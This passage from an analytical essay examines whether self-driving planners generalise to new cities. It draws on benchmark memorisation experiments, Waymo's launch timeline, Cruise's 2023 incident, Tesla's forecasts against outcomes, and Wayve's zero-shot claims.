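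Löwens and colleagues then checked whether the ordinary, camera-based DrivoR depended on places it had memorised in training. When trained without any Pittsburgh scenes, it scored 42.7 on Pittsburgh, compared with 39.0 for the version that had trained on the city. They also withheld two towns from training on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, and DrivoR's driving score barely changed (61.2 against 61.0).

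When Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with other models, they got the opposite result. After training without Pittsburgh data, DiffusionDrive's score on Pittsburgh scenes fell by 10.8 points and Latent TransFuser's by 10.6, while both models' scores fell by less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP's score fell by 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

The two teams used different tests. Poh and colleagues scored recorded scenes, while Löwens and colleagues used NAVSIM's second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Its first stage also uses recorded scenes. The second stage places the car at other positions, up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path, and gives the planner computer-generated views from there. The final score is the product of the two stages:

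combined score = recorded-stage score × generated-stage score

Memorisation may help less in the second stage. Knowing the usual path through a junction is less useful when the car starts away from it, and the generated images may look different enough to make the place harder to recognise.

However, that effect would have to be large to explain the whole disagreement. Poh and colleagues found that Latent TransFuser's Pittsburgh score on the recorded stage alone fell by about a quarter, from 62.3 to 46.4. If DrivoR's had fallen by as much, its generated-stage score would have needed to rise by almost half to produce the combined 42.7. DrivoR also seems susceptible to memorisation. In the geographic-split experiment, it lost 9.1 points at Pittsburgh places where a training drive had passed, more than Latent TransFuser's 7.7.

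Chance is probably part of the explanation. Löwens and colleagues report one score for each version of DrivoR, without error bars, and the recorded Pittsburgh scenes in this test come from only 19 drives. The teams may also have removed different data, since Löwens and colleagues say they kept about 80% of the training set, while Poh and colleagues kept 91%.

To settle the matter, someone should train DrivoR and Latent TransFuser several times each, with and without Pittsburgh, and report the two stages separately. They should also test a model without sensors in the same way, as a control. If the loss appears only on recorded scenes, both teams are right about their own tests. If it appears in both stages, Löwens and colleagues' result was probably due to chance. If DrivoR loses nothing in either, Poh and colleagues' Pittsburgh result does not apply to every planner. The answer also affects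 which benchmark to trust, because Cao and colleagues found that two-stage scores track full-simulation results better than single-stage scores do.

In the geographic-split experiment, DrivoR beat Ego-MLP by 28.8 points when training and test locations overlapped and by 26.9 when they didn't, so most of its advantage doesn't come from remembering places. But the leading planners are now only a few points apart, and *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls the original test split "largely saturated". DrivoR's published score of 93.7 is only about one point below the 95 that *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives for human drivers. Losing 3.4 points on unfamiliar streets would make that gap more than three times as large.

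### When memory is useful

A robotaxi company may want its cars to remember places. Waymo maps its service area before it opens, and ignoring that information would not help a car that drives only on those streets. Some researchers add such memory on purpose. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives planners stored views of the route ahead. The original NAVSIM split may even be the more realistic test for a product that stays on familiar streets.

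But engineers can inspect a map stored in a file, correct it after roadworks and see which areas it covers. The car can also compare the map with what its sensors detect, as Waymo's cars do, according to the public education site Let's Talk Self-Driving. If a network has memorised streets in its weights instead, nobody can easily list them or delete a junction that no longer exists.

However useful memory is on familiar streets, a planner has no memory of the streets in a new city, so its score on familiar streets overstates how well it will do there. Memorisation also complicates experiments that train a planner in one city and test it in another. If the home-city test includes streets from the training set, part of the drop in score in the new city comes from leaving memorised streets rather than from anything unusual about the new city.

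It isn't clear how much harder a new city is than a new district of a familiar one. When Poh and colleagues withheld only some districts of Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive lost about 14 points there, compared with 10.8 when they withheld the whole city. Latent TransFuser lost about 7 points with some districts withheld and 10.6 with the whole city withheld. The two experiments used different test scenes, so these figures don't show which change is harder for the models.

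## How has Waymo moved from city to city?

In October 2017, Waymo first sent cars onto public roads with nobody at the wheel, in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler. By the end of 2025, it was carrying the public in five metropolitan areas, and in 2026 it added ten more cities. These launches are much weaker evidence than a geographic split, but outsiders can use their dates to check whether Waymo is taking less time to launch in new cities.

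### Fifteen cities in nine years

In this table, "first public riders" means the first members of the public to ride without a human driver, usually by invitation or from a waiting list.

| City | Rider-only driving begins | First public riders | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Oct 2017 | by early 2020 | Oct 2020 |
| San Francisco | Mar 2022 | Nov 2022 | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | early 2023 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024 |
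| Austin | Mar 2024 | by Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 |
| Atlanta | by June 2025 | by June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Miami | Nov 2025 | Jan or early Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 |
| Dallas | soon after Miami | Feb 2026 | 4 Aug 2026 |
| Houston | soon after Miami | Feb 2026 | 20 Aug 2026 |
| San Antonio | soon after Miami | Feb 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Orlando | soon after Miami | Feb 2026 | date unclear |
| Nashville | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
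| Las Vegas | 8 July 2026 | 14 Sept 2026 | not by late Oct 2026 |
| San Diego | July or Aug 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Tampa | July or Aug 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Denver | July or Aug 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | not by late Oct 2026 |

Most of the 2026 dates come from Waymo's blog, where the company announced the full openings of Nashville, Dallas and Houston, and later those of San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo had promised to open Miami to the public in the new year, and its count of cities rose from five in November 2025 to six on 5 February 2026, so Miami must have opened between the new year and that date. KISM reported that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando then opened together to a limited number of riders. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Las Vegas went rider-only on 8 July, with Denver, San Diego and Tampa due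 within weeks.

The number of "Waymo cities" depends on which stage of service is counted. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put it at 15 in mid-August, but only 11 had public riders. Waymo was preparing or running employee rides in the other four. On 1 September, Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) counted 14, and Las Vegas became the 15th two weeks later. In November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 "operating areas". That would match the number of cities open to anyone if Orlando was one of them and Denver and Las Vegas were not.

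Waymo has also blurred the stages of its launches. On 8 July, it wrote that anyone could download the app and hail a car in "over 10 cities". It served 11 cities then, but according to its own later notices, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio had not yet opened to everyone, so the true number was at most eight.

The count of cities with public riders still stood at 15 at the start of December 2026.

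### Are the intervals getting shorter?

Waymo took about eight months to go from rider-only driving to its first public riders in San Francisco, and about as long in Los Angeles. It took far less time in the cities it launched in 2026. Where a notice gives only the month, the table shows the range of possible intervals.

| City | Rider-only to first public riders | First public riders to open to anyone |
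|---|---|---|
| Miami | 6 to 11 weeks | 10 to 15 weeks |
| Dallas | under 15 weeks | 22 to 26 weeks |
| Houston | under 15 weeks | 25 to 29 weeks |
| San Antonio | under 15 weeks | 33 to 36 weeks |
| Nashville | 7 to 11 weeks | 8 to 12 weeks |
| San Diego, Tampa | under 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Las Vegas | 10 weeks | more than 5 weeks |

The first interval shortened, mostly before 2026. Since Miami, it has stayed at roughly two months, and Las Vegas, the most recent city, may have taken longer than Miami.

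The second interval, from first riders to full opening, varies much more and doesn't follow the order of the launches. Waymo took its first riders in San Antonio a couple of months before it did in Nashville, but opened fully in San Antonio almost four months later than in Nashville. The cars are already carrying the public by this stage, so the wait probably has more to do with how many cars Waymo can spare than with how well they drive. I wouldn't use the length of the wait, which was eight months in San Antonio and six weeks in San Diego, to judge how hard a city's streets are to drive.

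The most informative interval would be the one before these two, from the first local driving to the day Waymo removes the human driver. That is when Waymo finds out what its system cannot do in the new city and fixes it. The starting date is often ambiguous, because Waymo takes cars to many places on "road trips" that do not necessarily lead to a launch, according to *The Verge*'s story *Waymo to test in 10 new cities in 2025*. Las Vegas and San Diego were the first two stops that year. Nearly a year and a half passed before Waymo removed the human driver in either city, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that time it spent improving the driving there.

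Waymo seems to have moved into Tampa much more quickly. In November 2025, Fast Company (2025) listed 19 places where Waymo was about to start rider-only driving, was preparing a service or was collecting data. Tampa wasn't on the list, but Waymo was carrying public riders there less than ten months later. Tampa got public rides before Boston, Buffalo, New Orleans, New York, Philadelphia, Seattle and Tokyo, where Waymo had already been driving and collecting data in November.

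### The entry procedure

Waymo follows much the same sequence in every city, starting with people driving the cars manually. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that for its 2025 road trips, Waymo planned to send fewer than ten cars to each city for a couple of months, with trained specialists at the wheel at all times. The specialists were to start with the densest and most complex districts, including city centres and freeways. In cities where Waymo intends to launch, it also uses data from the manual drives to make its map. When Waymo began driving in Sacramento in February 2026, its *From the road* (2026) promised the same "step-by-step approach" as in its six existing cities.

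Next, the software takes over the driving while a specialist stays behind the wheel. In *Safe, Routine, Ready*, Waymo says it compares the system's performance in each new city with "a proven baseline" to validate the system and find local peculiarities. Waymo doesn't say what the baseline is. It could be the system's own record in an established city, a standard based on human drivers, or a set of pass marks for particular manoeuvres, and some of these would be harder to meet than others.

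If the comparison shows a problem, Waymo refines the AI, tests the change on the road and in simulation, and includes it in a regular software release. Improvements made for one city can therefore reach cars in the others. Ullrich and colleagues instead propose separate tuning for each country, but Waymo's approach has so far only had to work within one country.

Before Waymo takes the specialist out of the car, it puts the system through a formal safety review, for which it has published the acceptance criteria. Some states also require permits. Employees then ride without a driver for some weeks, followed by people from the waiting list and finally everyone else. Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas by the time it opened the service there to everyone.

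Waymo may open a city to everyone before its cars can drive on all the roads there. When Dallas opened in August 2026, Waymo had not yet begun rider-only testing on the city's freeways. By November it had offered freeway rides in only five of its areas, and it then paused them.

Waymo's first comparison of its system with the baseline in a new city comes close to a test of zero-shot transfer, because the driving policy has had no local training at that point. The car would still have a local map, as the policies of Wang and colleagues did, but the result would show how well the policy itself works in a new city. Waymo has presumably run this comparison in at least ten cities, but it has not published the results.

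### "Out of the box"

Before Waymo's 2025 road trips, its product manager Nick Rose told *The Verge* that new American cities differ in subtle ways, and that Waymo wanted to see how its system handled the differences "out of the box without having to retrain or make adjustments" (quoted in SlashGear's *Waymo Is Spreading To More Cities*, 2025). Rose also said that Waymo was looking for places that would challenge the system and look very different, which makes the road trips a better sample of new cities than the launches.

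While a human drives the car, Waymo could test its software by running it in the background and comparing its plans with what the driver did. It could also replay recordings of the drive in a simulator. The first method has the same weakness as the open-loop tests of research planners, because the software never steers.

Waymo's only published result from the San Diego visit is one sentence in *From the road* (2025), which reported in November 2025 that the system "is easily adapting here". "Adapting" could mean that the system drove well without any changes, or that Waymo changed it and the changes worked. Rose had asked which of these would happen.

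### "Fewer with every city"

In *Safe, Routine, Ready*, Waymo makes the more specific claim that the local nuances for which it has to refine its AI "are becoming fewer with every city". Waymo could support this with a list of cities and the changes each one needed, but it hasn't published one. It also hasn't released the amount of local data it trained on or the system's performance before and after refinement.

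The launch dates give the claim some indirect support. Waymo removed the drivers in five cities within weeks of each other, which it could hardly have done if each had needed years of work, as Phoenix did. A Waymo executive also told Fast Company that Atlanta had gone faster than the city before it. Waymo reports that its cars in Atlanta have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but crash rates describe the service after whatever refinement it needed, so they don't show how long that refinement took.

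Even if the claim is true, it may say little about generalisation. Suppose that local quirk *i* exists in a fraction pᵢ of cities, that Waymo picks cities at random, and that it fixes each quirk the first time it meets it. The expected number of new quirks in the *n*th city is then:

new quirks in city n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Every term in the sum shrinks as *n* grows, so the number falls with every city, whatever the quirks are. This would happen even if the system could not generalise and its engineers simply kept a growing list of fixes. Waymo's choice of cities probably makes the number fall faster, because after Austin it went to three more cities in Texas, which share a traffic code and presumably many driving habits.

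By the same formula, the quirks left to discover after many cities are mostly rare ones. A quirk found in half of all cities has a 50% chance of being a new problem in the first city, but only a 0.05% chance in the eleventh. For a quirk found in one city out of a hundred, the chance falls only from 1% to 0.9%. If there are thousands of such rare quirks, each new city will keep producing some.

That may be why The Star's report seems to contradict Waymo's. It describes cars that keep running into unexpected situations as the company adds cities. The number of new problems per city can fall while the total rises, especially when the fleet is driving more miles. Unlike a list of fixes, a system that generalises would handle the rare quirks correctly the first time. Measuring that would require Waymo to report how often its unmodified software failed in the first weeks of supervised driving in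 each city.

### Money, cars, permits and weather

Faster launches also have causes unrelated to how well the driving policy generalises, including money. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion investment round, and an investor quoted in the announcement expected it to take the service to 20 additional cities. A company with that much capital can prepare ten cities at once, even if each takes as much work as before. Launch dates alone therefore can't show whether new cities have become easier to prepare or Waymo has put more people to work on them.

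Waymo also has more cars to send. It had about 4,000 in May 2026, and its Arizona factory was working towards a capacity of tens of thousands a year (Quartz, 2026). *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) reports that Las Vegas, Denver and San Diego were the first cities where the Ojai, a new van built by the Chinese company Zeekr, made up most of the fleet. A shortage of cars would have delayed these launches, however well Waymo's software drove.

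Permits probably determined when Waymo's San Diego service opened. Waymo had visited the city by early 2025 and was satisfied with the system's progress by November, but was still working to expand its permits. California approved San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August 2026 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*), and the San Diego service opened about two weeks later. *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (Claims Journal, 2026) had reported in February that the company can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides in months, but that progress elsewhere would be much slower, especially where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. A slow launch could therefore result from difficult streets or only from delays in lawmaking.

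The weather in the new cities was mostly mild. Nine of the ten are in Florida, Texas, Tennessee, Nevada or southern California. The tenth, Denver, opened on 1 September, so its first winter with public riders was only beginning in December. Fast Company's list from November 2025 fits this pattern. Of the seven cities then "coming soon", Nashville, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver have opened, while Detroit, Washington and London have not. None of the seven cities listed at an earlier stage has opened, and four of those are in the snowy north-east. But several northern cities also have stricter or unfinished rules, so it's hard to say how much of the delay is due to snow.

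Waymo can also open in a city sooner by starting with a smaller area. Its Las Vegas service began with 24 square miles around the Strip, and the company says it will expand across the region over time. In one week in October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five other areas, more than ten times the size of the Las Vegas service. An extension like that may involve more unfamiliar streets than a launch in a new city, but it doesn't increase the number of cities served.

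Technical progress must explain some of the acceleration, because Waymo could not have operated in five cities without drivers, whatever its funding, if the system had needed a specialist in each car. The dates can't show how much it explains, since Waymo's capital grew and its cars and software improved over the same years.

### No launch has left the United States

All 15 of Waymo's cities are American, so its cars have never carried the public where people drive on the left, road signs follow another system or the law differs in most respects. In Ullrich and colleagues' terms, the launches have mostly tested covariate shift, with some concept shift from state laws and local habits. Waymo will face much larger concept shifts in London, Tokyo and Singapore.

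Waymo's cars have been in Tokyo since April 2025, longer than Waymo took to prepare Tampa, but Tokyo still had no public service by the autumn of 2026. This doesn't prove that Tokyo is technically hard, because Waymo also needs local partners and permission there. The record is clearer in London, where Waymo announced its service in October 2025, with a passenger pilot due in April 2026 and a commercial service in September. Popa lists three approvals that Waymo still lacked in late August, from the agency that certifies vehicles, the agency that issues passenger permits and Transport for London. In September, no operator had permission to sell driverless rides in the city.

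Waymo planned to begin mapping its first German city in the autumn of 2026 and then to test with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Its insurance plans list Munich and London as its first European deployments. It has also announced services in Singapore and Madrid. In Toronto, it aims to carry its first riders in 2028, after a much longer preparation than any recent American city has needed. People in Toronto drive on the right, and the city looks much like Chicago, so rules and winter seem likelier reasons for the delay than unfamiliar traffic.

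### Forecasts and outcomes

In March 2018, Waymo and Jaguar announced that they would build up to 20,000 self-driving electric cars in the first two years of production, enough for as many as a million trips a day. In November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 vehicles and gave "over half a million" trips a week, according to figures collected in FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*. That is a little over 70,000 trips a day, or 7% of the number in the announcement. The announced figures also work out to 50 trips per car per day, about three times the current rate.

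Waymo has still grown very fast since then. HumanProgress, quoting TechCrunch, noted that its paid rides rose from 10,000 a week in early 2023 to 200,000 in early 2025, and Waymo announced 500,000 in late March 2026. It had already set a target of a million a week by the end of 2026, which it repeated in May. But it has not announced a higher ridership figure since March. Ridership has probably grown, because the cars' weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. Unless Waymo has nearly doubled its rides without saying so, it will miss the target.

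Missing a million rides a week would be weak evidence against Waymo's driving policy, because the cause could be too few vehicles. Half a million rides a week from 4,488 vehicles is about 111 per vehicle. At that rate, a million rides a week would take about 9,000 vehicles, twice as many as Waymo has.

The target of 20 cities is harder to score because Waymo and the people around it have described it in different ways. The investor in the February funding round spoke of 20 additional cities. Claims Journal reported a plan to "expand testing and launch new commercial services" across 20 cities during the year, in the US and abroad. If the target means 20 new cities with paying passengers, Waymo had reached ten by early December. If cities where it only tests also count, it has almost certainly succeeded, since it was driving or preparing to drive in Sacramento, Detroit, Washington, Tokyo,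 London and many other places.

Waymo has done better at predicting individual American launches about a year ahead. In November 2024, it planned to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, ABC News reported, and it opened in both. In September 2025, it promised to open in Nashville in 2026 and offer rides through the Lyft app later that year, Tech Brew (2025) reported. It opened there in April and began the Lyft rides at the end of August. Waymo also hoped to reach San Diego in 2026 and Las Vegas that summer, according to The Robot Report. It opened in Las Vegas on 14 September, about a week before summer ended.

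These successes are good evidence that Waymo can repeat its launch process on a schedule, at least in American cities it has already scouted. But the schedule allows months for local adaptation, so Waymo can meet it even if the cars don't drive well on their first day in a city.

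## How have other developers fared outside their first cities?

Waymo has done better than any of its American rivals, so its record alone would make expanding to new cities look easier than most developers have found it. Like Waymo, Cruise, Baidu, WeRide, Pony.ai and Zoox map a city in detail before running cars there without staff on board. Tesla and Wayve don't use such maps, and argue that this will let them expand faster. Until the end of 2025, only companies that used these maps had carried the public without staff on board, though Tesla and Wayve had driven in far more places with someone at the wheel. Tesla started to catch up in carrying passengers without staff in 2026.

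### Cruise failed in its home city

Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, developed its self-driving system in San Francisco because the streets there were hard to drive. Co-founder Kyle Vogt argued that cars met difficult situations there far more often than in the suburbs of Phoenix, so a system that could handle those situations would handle most other American cities more easily.

Cruise gave the public its first driverless rides in February 2022. That September, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, promised service in Phoenix and Austin within about 90 days, and the first passengers rode in both cities shortly before Christmas. Both services were small and covered limited areas. Waymo, by comparison, may have needed up to ten months in Tampa, one of its quicker launches. Cruise added Houston in October 2023 while testing with drivers in several other cities.

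On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then began pulling over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent later found that the car had moved out of traffic because its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service in every city. In 2024, it admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

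The car was in San Francisco, the city Cruise knew best, and its error had nothing to do with local streets or customs, so this wasn't a failure of transfer. The car would probably have made the same error in Phoenix, and Cruise had to recall the software in all 950 of its cars. When a whole fleet runs the same software, the software's faults carry over to new cities along with its abilities.

But Cruise's expansion isn't good evidence of successful transfer either. The company operated without drivers in Phoenix and Austin for only ten months, and most of its driverless miles were in San Francisco, so there is too little data to tell whether its cars were less safe in the new cities. In September 2023, about 20 of them jammed streets near the University of Texas at Austin, much as others had in San Francisco.

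Cruise returned to Phoenix, Dallas and Houston in 2024 with humans at the wheel. That December, General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing increasing competition and the time and money the business would need to grow.

### Tesla with a human at the wheel

In April 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that once the company's system worked in a few American cities, it would work anywhere in the country. Tesla's cars use cameras, without lidar, and ordinary navigation maps rather than the detailed kind that Waymo makes. But Tesla trains its system on video from customers' cars, so it probably has recordings from every large American city. Its launches in those cities therefore can't test zero-shot transfer, even though Tesla doesn't make detailed maps of them.

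Many customers already use a version called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a level 2 system, which means the owner has to supervise it. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. By then it was available in nine European Union countries, where more than 100,000 users had driven about 100 million miles with it.

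These miles are good evidence that a system without detailed maps can function across a wide range of roads, signs and traffic laws, but much weaker evidence that it could do so unsupervised. If a car needed its owner to step in once every 1,000 miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to do so about once a month and might still be very happy with the car. At the same rate, a driverless fleet covering a million miles a week would need 1,000 interventions a week, with nobody there to make them. Outsiders would need to know how often owners take over in each country to judge how well FSD transfers, and Tesla doesn't publish that.

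### Tesla without one

Tesla's driverless service has spread much more slowly than FSD. The company opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Each car carried an employee who could intervene. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where the service started a month later, the employee sat in the driver's seat. Musk had said before the Austin launch that Tesla would keep the cars there to the safest parts of the city and away from junctions they might not handle. Tesla had claimed its system would work anywhere, but it began with tight operating limits, as its rivals had.

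Tesla gave its first public rides without an employee in the car in January 2026. Signs that the whole Austin fleet had become driverless came only in August, 14 months after the service opened, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

By 2 November, Tesla was offering rides without staff on board in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). 闫's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) counted eight cities at the same time, but that total includes California, where the cars presumably still carried a driver. San Antonio may have become the eighth city with driverless rides on 9 November, according to DoNews' *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥* (2026), a machine-written news item.

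Tesla expanded its driverless service from one city to seven in under a year, whereas Waymo took about eight years to reach five. But Waymo also serves every one of Tesla's seven cities except Fort Worth, which is next to Dallas. So Tesla has not yet shown that working without maps lets it operate in cities where a company that uses maps can't.

Fort Worth was Tesla's first new city in about three months. Tesla may have been short of vehicles or wanted more evidence that they were safe. State law is unlikely to explain the wait, since Tesla was already running driverless cars in a neighboring Texas city.

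Tesla publishes its driverless mileage only as occasional totals. Its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). At the end of September, 苏 put the total at almost 2 million. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, which Kothari notes may include supervised driving. The 10 million could also be entirely driverless, since the earlier figures imply growth of 18% to 20% a week, and nine more weeks at that rate would have brought driverless mileage to roughly 9 or 10 million.

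Tesla discloses less about its crashes than Waymo does. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving. Throughout 2025, Tesla withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo made its descriptions public. Tesla's website gives the distance between collisions for FSD (Supervised), but that figure reflects the software and a supervising driver together. Tesla has not published robotaxi mileage by city, so outsiders can't work out whether its cars crash more often in Dallas than in Austin.

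Tesla also restricted who could watch its biggest launch of the year. In September, it began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. According to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*, the launch was closed to the press and public, and the guests were employees and fans.

### Musk's forecasts

Musk has been predicting driverless Teslas for a decade. The last two forecasts in this table come from Tesla's results in October 2026. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported the forecast about customers' cars, and *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reported the one about the Cybercab.

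| Date | Forecast by Musk or Tesla | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It did not |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; about 1,300 in December 2026, some of them probably with drivers |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin and the Bay Area only, with staff in the cars |
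| October 2025 | No safety staff in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | First public rides without staff in January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas by the end of June 2026 | Three at most by the deadline; Orlando and Tampa in late July; not Phoenix or Las Vegas by early November |
| October 2026 | Driverless FSD in customers' own cars in 2027 | Not yet due |
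| October 2026 | The Cybercab may reach private buyers by the end of 2026 | Not yet due |

Tesla missed every deadline in the table that has passed, though its recent forecasts came much closer than its early ones. Six years after its deadline for a million robotaxis, Tesla was still short by a factor of almost 800. Of the seven cities named in its January 2026 forecast, Tesla had launched in five within about a month of the deadline. Part of the improvement comes from predicting less, since seven cities are a much smaller target than half the country. In November 2026, Tesla's driverless service was still limited to Texas and Florida, which together hold about a sixth of the US population.

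Musk has repeatedly treated driving well under supervision as a sign that driverless service across the country was close, and the table gives little reason to trust that inference. His missed forecasts don't prove that the system can't generalise, since he could be right about what it will eventually do and far too optimistic about when.

Putting driverless FSD in customers' cars would test his claim much better than another robotaxi launch. Tesla chooses where its robotaxis go, but owners would want to drive on rural roads, in snow and in towns that Tesla had never prepared for. If Tesla allowed that, the system would have to generalise. Tesla would be conceding that the system does not yet work everywhere if it limited owners to certain cities and weather.

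Selling the Cybercab early would prove much less. Dow says buyers wouldn't be able to use the car at all. 苏 reported that the federal car-safety regulator had also sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified that a vehicle without driving controls met safety standards.

### Wayve in America and Germany

Wayve claims one model can work in different countries. It runs its existing model in a new country with a safety operator at the wheel and records local driving. It then adds the recordings to its data from other countries, trains the model further and tests it again. Unlike most developers, Wayve has given some information about how the model performed before it was trained on any local data.

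The move from Britain to the United States was the hardest at first, because the model had never trained on roads where cars drive on the right. It also had to learn to handle four-way stops, turn right on red and join freeways from short ramps. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, its performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and fortyfold after 500. EV Magazine says the model then matched its British performance, but Wayve's press release, published by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, says only that it was "approaching" that level.

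Neither account defines "performance" or gives an absolute figure, but the ratios still reveal a good deal. If the model was roughly 40 times better after training on American data, and that put it level with Britain, it must have started at about a fortieth of its British level. In Germany, a model trained on British and American data did three times as well before any local training as the first model had done in America. If Wayve used the same measure throughout:

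Germany before local data ÷ Britain ≈ 3/40 = 7.5%

If the measure is the distance between takeovers, and the car went 100 miles between them in Britain, it would have gone about 7.5 miles in Germany and 2.5 in America before local training. EV Magazine's wording could also mean that the factor of 40 came on top of the factor of 5, in which case both distances would be a fifth as long. Either way, the "impressive zero-shot performance" in Germany that EV Magazine describes was probably far below Wayve's performance in Britain.

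Wayve attributes the better start in Germany to more varied training data. That is plausible, since the company also found that training on several countries together worked better than training on local data alone, and some of the research planners had gained more from extra data from elsewhere than from a small local set. But the model also faced a smaller change in Germany than it had in America, because both countries drive on the right and it already had 500 hours of practice driving on that side.

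The American result is strong evidence that adaptation works. A fivefold increase in local data, from 100 to 500 hours, improved performance eightfold, so returns were not yet diminishing. Wayve needed only eight weeks to collect the data. However, it is unknown how good the adapted model was. During a Tech Brew (2025) ride in Detroit that September, the Wayve car encountered a construction worker directing traffic, and the safety operator had to take over. One ride can't establish a failure rate, but roadworks are common enough that a driverless car would need to handle them.

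### Wayve in Japan and 500 other cities

UKTN (2025) reported that Wayve's car completed its first drives in Japan on the first day, without maps or re-engineering. Traffic in Japan keeps left, as in Britain, but the signs and streets are very different. But an operator was on board to correct mistakes, so a completed drive could have involved anything from flawless driving to frequent takeovers.

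Wayve's performance in Japan doubled within a month, when local recordings made up 1% of the training data, according to EVMagz. Within three months, Wayve had a new model trained on 2% Japanese data. It reported gains of up to 275% in Japan, 210% in America, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain.

Japanese recordings can hardly be the main reason the model improved so much in Britain, so Wayve must have improved it in other ways too, perhaps with more data from elsewhere or better training methods. A 275% gain in Japan multiplies performance by 3.75, and a 150% gain in Britain multiplies it by 2.5. If these other improvements helped equally in both countries, the Japanese data contributed only a factor of 3.75/2.5, or 1.5. This estimate is rough because the published gains are maximums and may have different starting points.

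The small percentages are also a poor guide to the amount of local data. If Wayve trained on 100,000 hours in total, 1% would be 1,000 hours, twice what it collected in America.

Wayve's broadest claim is that it has driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. According to a company announcement on the website of OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that invests in Wayve, "zero-shot" means no fine-tuning for a particular city before driving there. The model's training data came from more than 70 countries, so it could include recordings from those cities.

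Wayve drove in all of the first 90 cities with human supervision. It reports that it had no earlier data from about 13 of them (14%) and only sparse data from car makers and other partners for another 47%. Its own test cars had already driven in the rest. Only the 13 or so cities with no earlier data count as zero-shot by the strict definition, and some of those may closely resemble places in the training set.

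Thirteen cities would still be a far better test than most companies have described in public, if Wayve reported how the car did there. The trip involved more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas, but Wayve's account doesn't give the number of takeovers. Wayve could publish the distance between takeovers separately for cities with no data, sparse data and plenty of data. Similar figures for all three groups would be the strongest public evidence yet that a driving policy generalises to new cities.

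Wayve's first passenger service opened in London, its home city. According to Wayve (2026), it began carrying Uber customers on 3 September 2026, and the cars can go anywhere in the city except its airports. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial. Each car has a licensed driver. The service is therefore not evidence that Wayve's system can transfer to a new city or operate without a driver, although it covers an unusually large area for a first launch.

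Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, argues that the car has a driver for legal rather than technical reasons. Wayve and Uber licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a driver. Since May, Britain has offered a permit for passenger trials without one, but by September no operator in London had completed the first stage of getting it. The law explains why Wayve couldn't leave the seat empty on the first day, but it doesn't show that the car was ready to drive alone. Wayve has also used human supervisors in American states that allow driverless cars.

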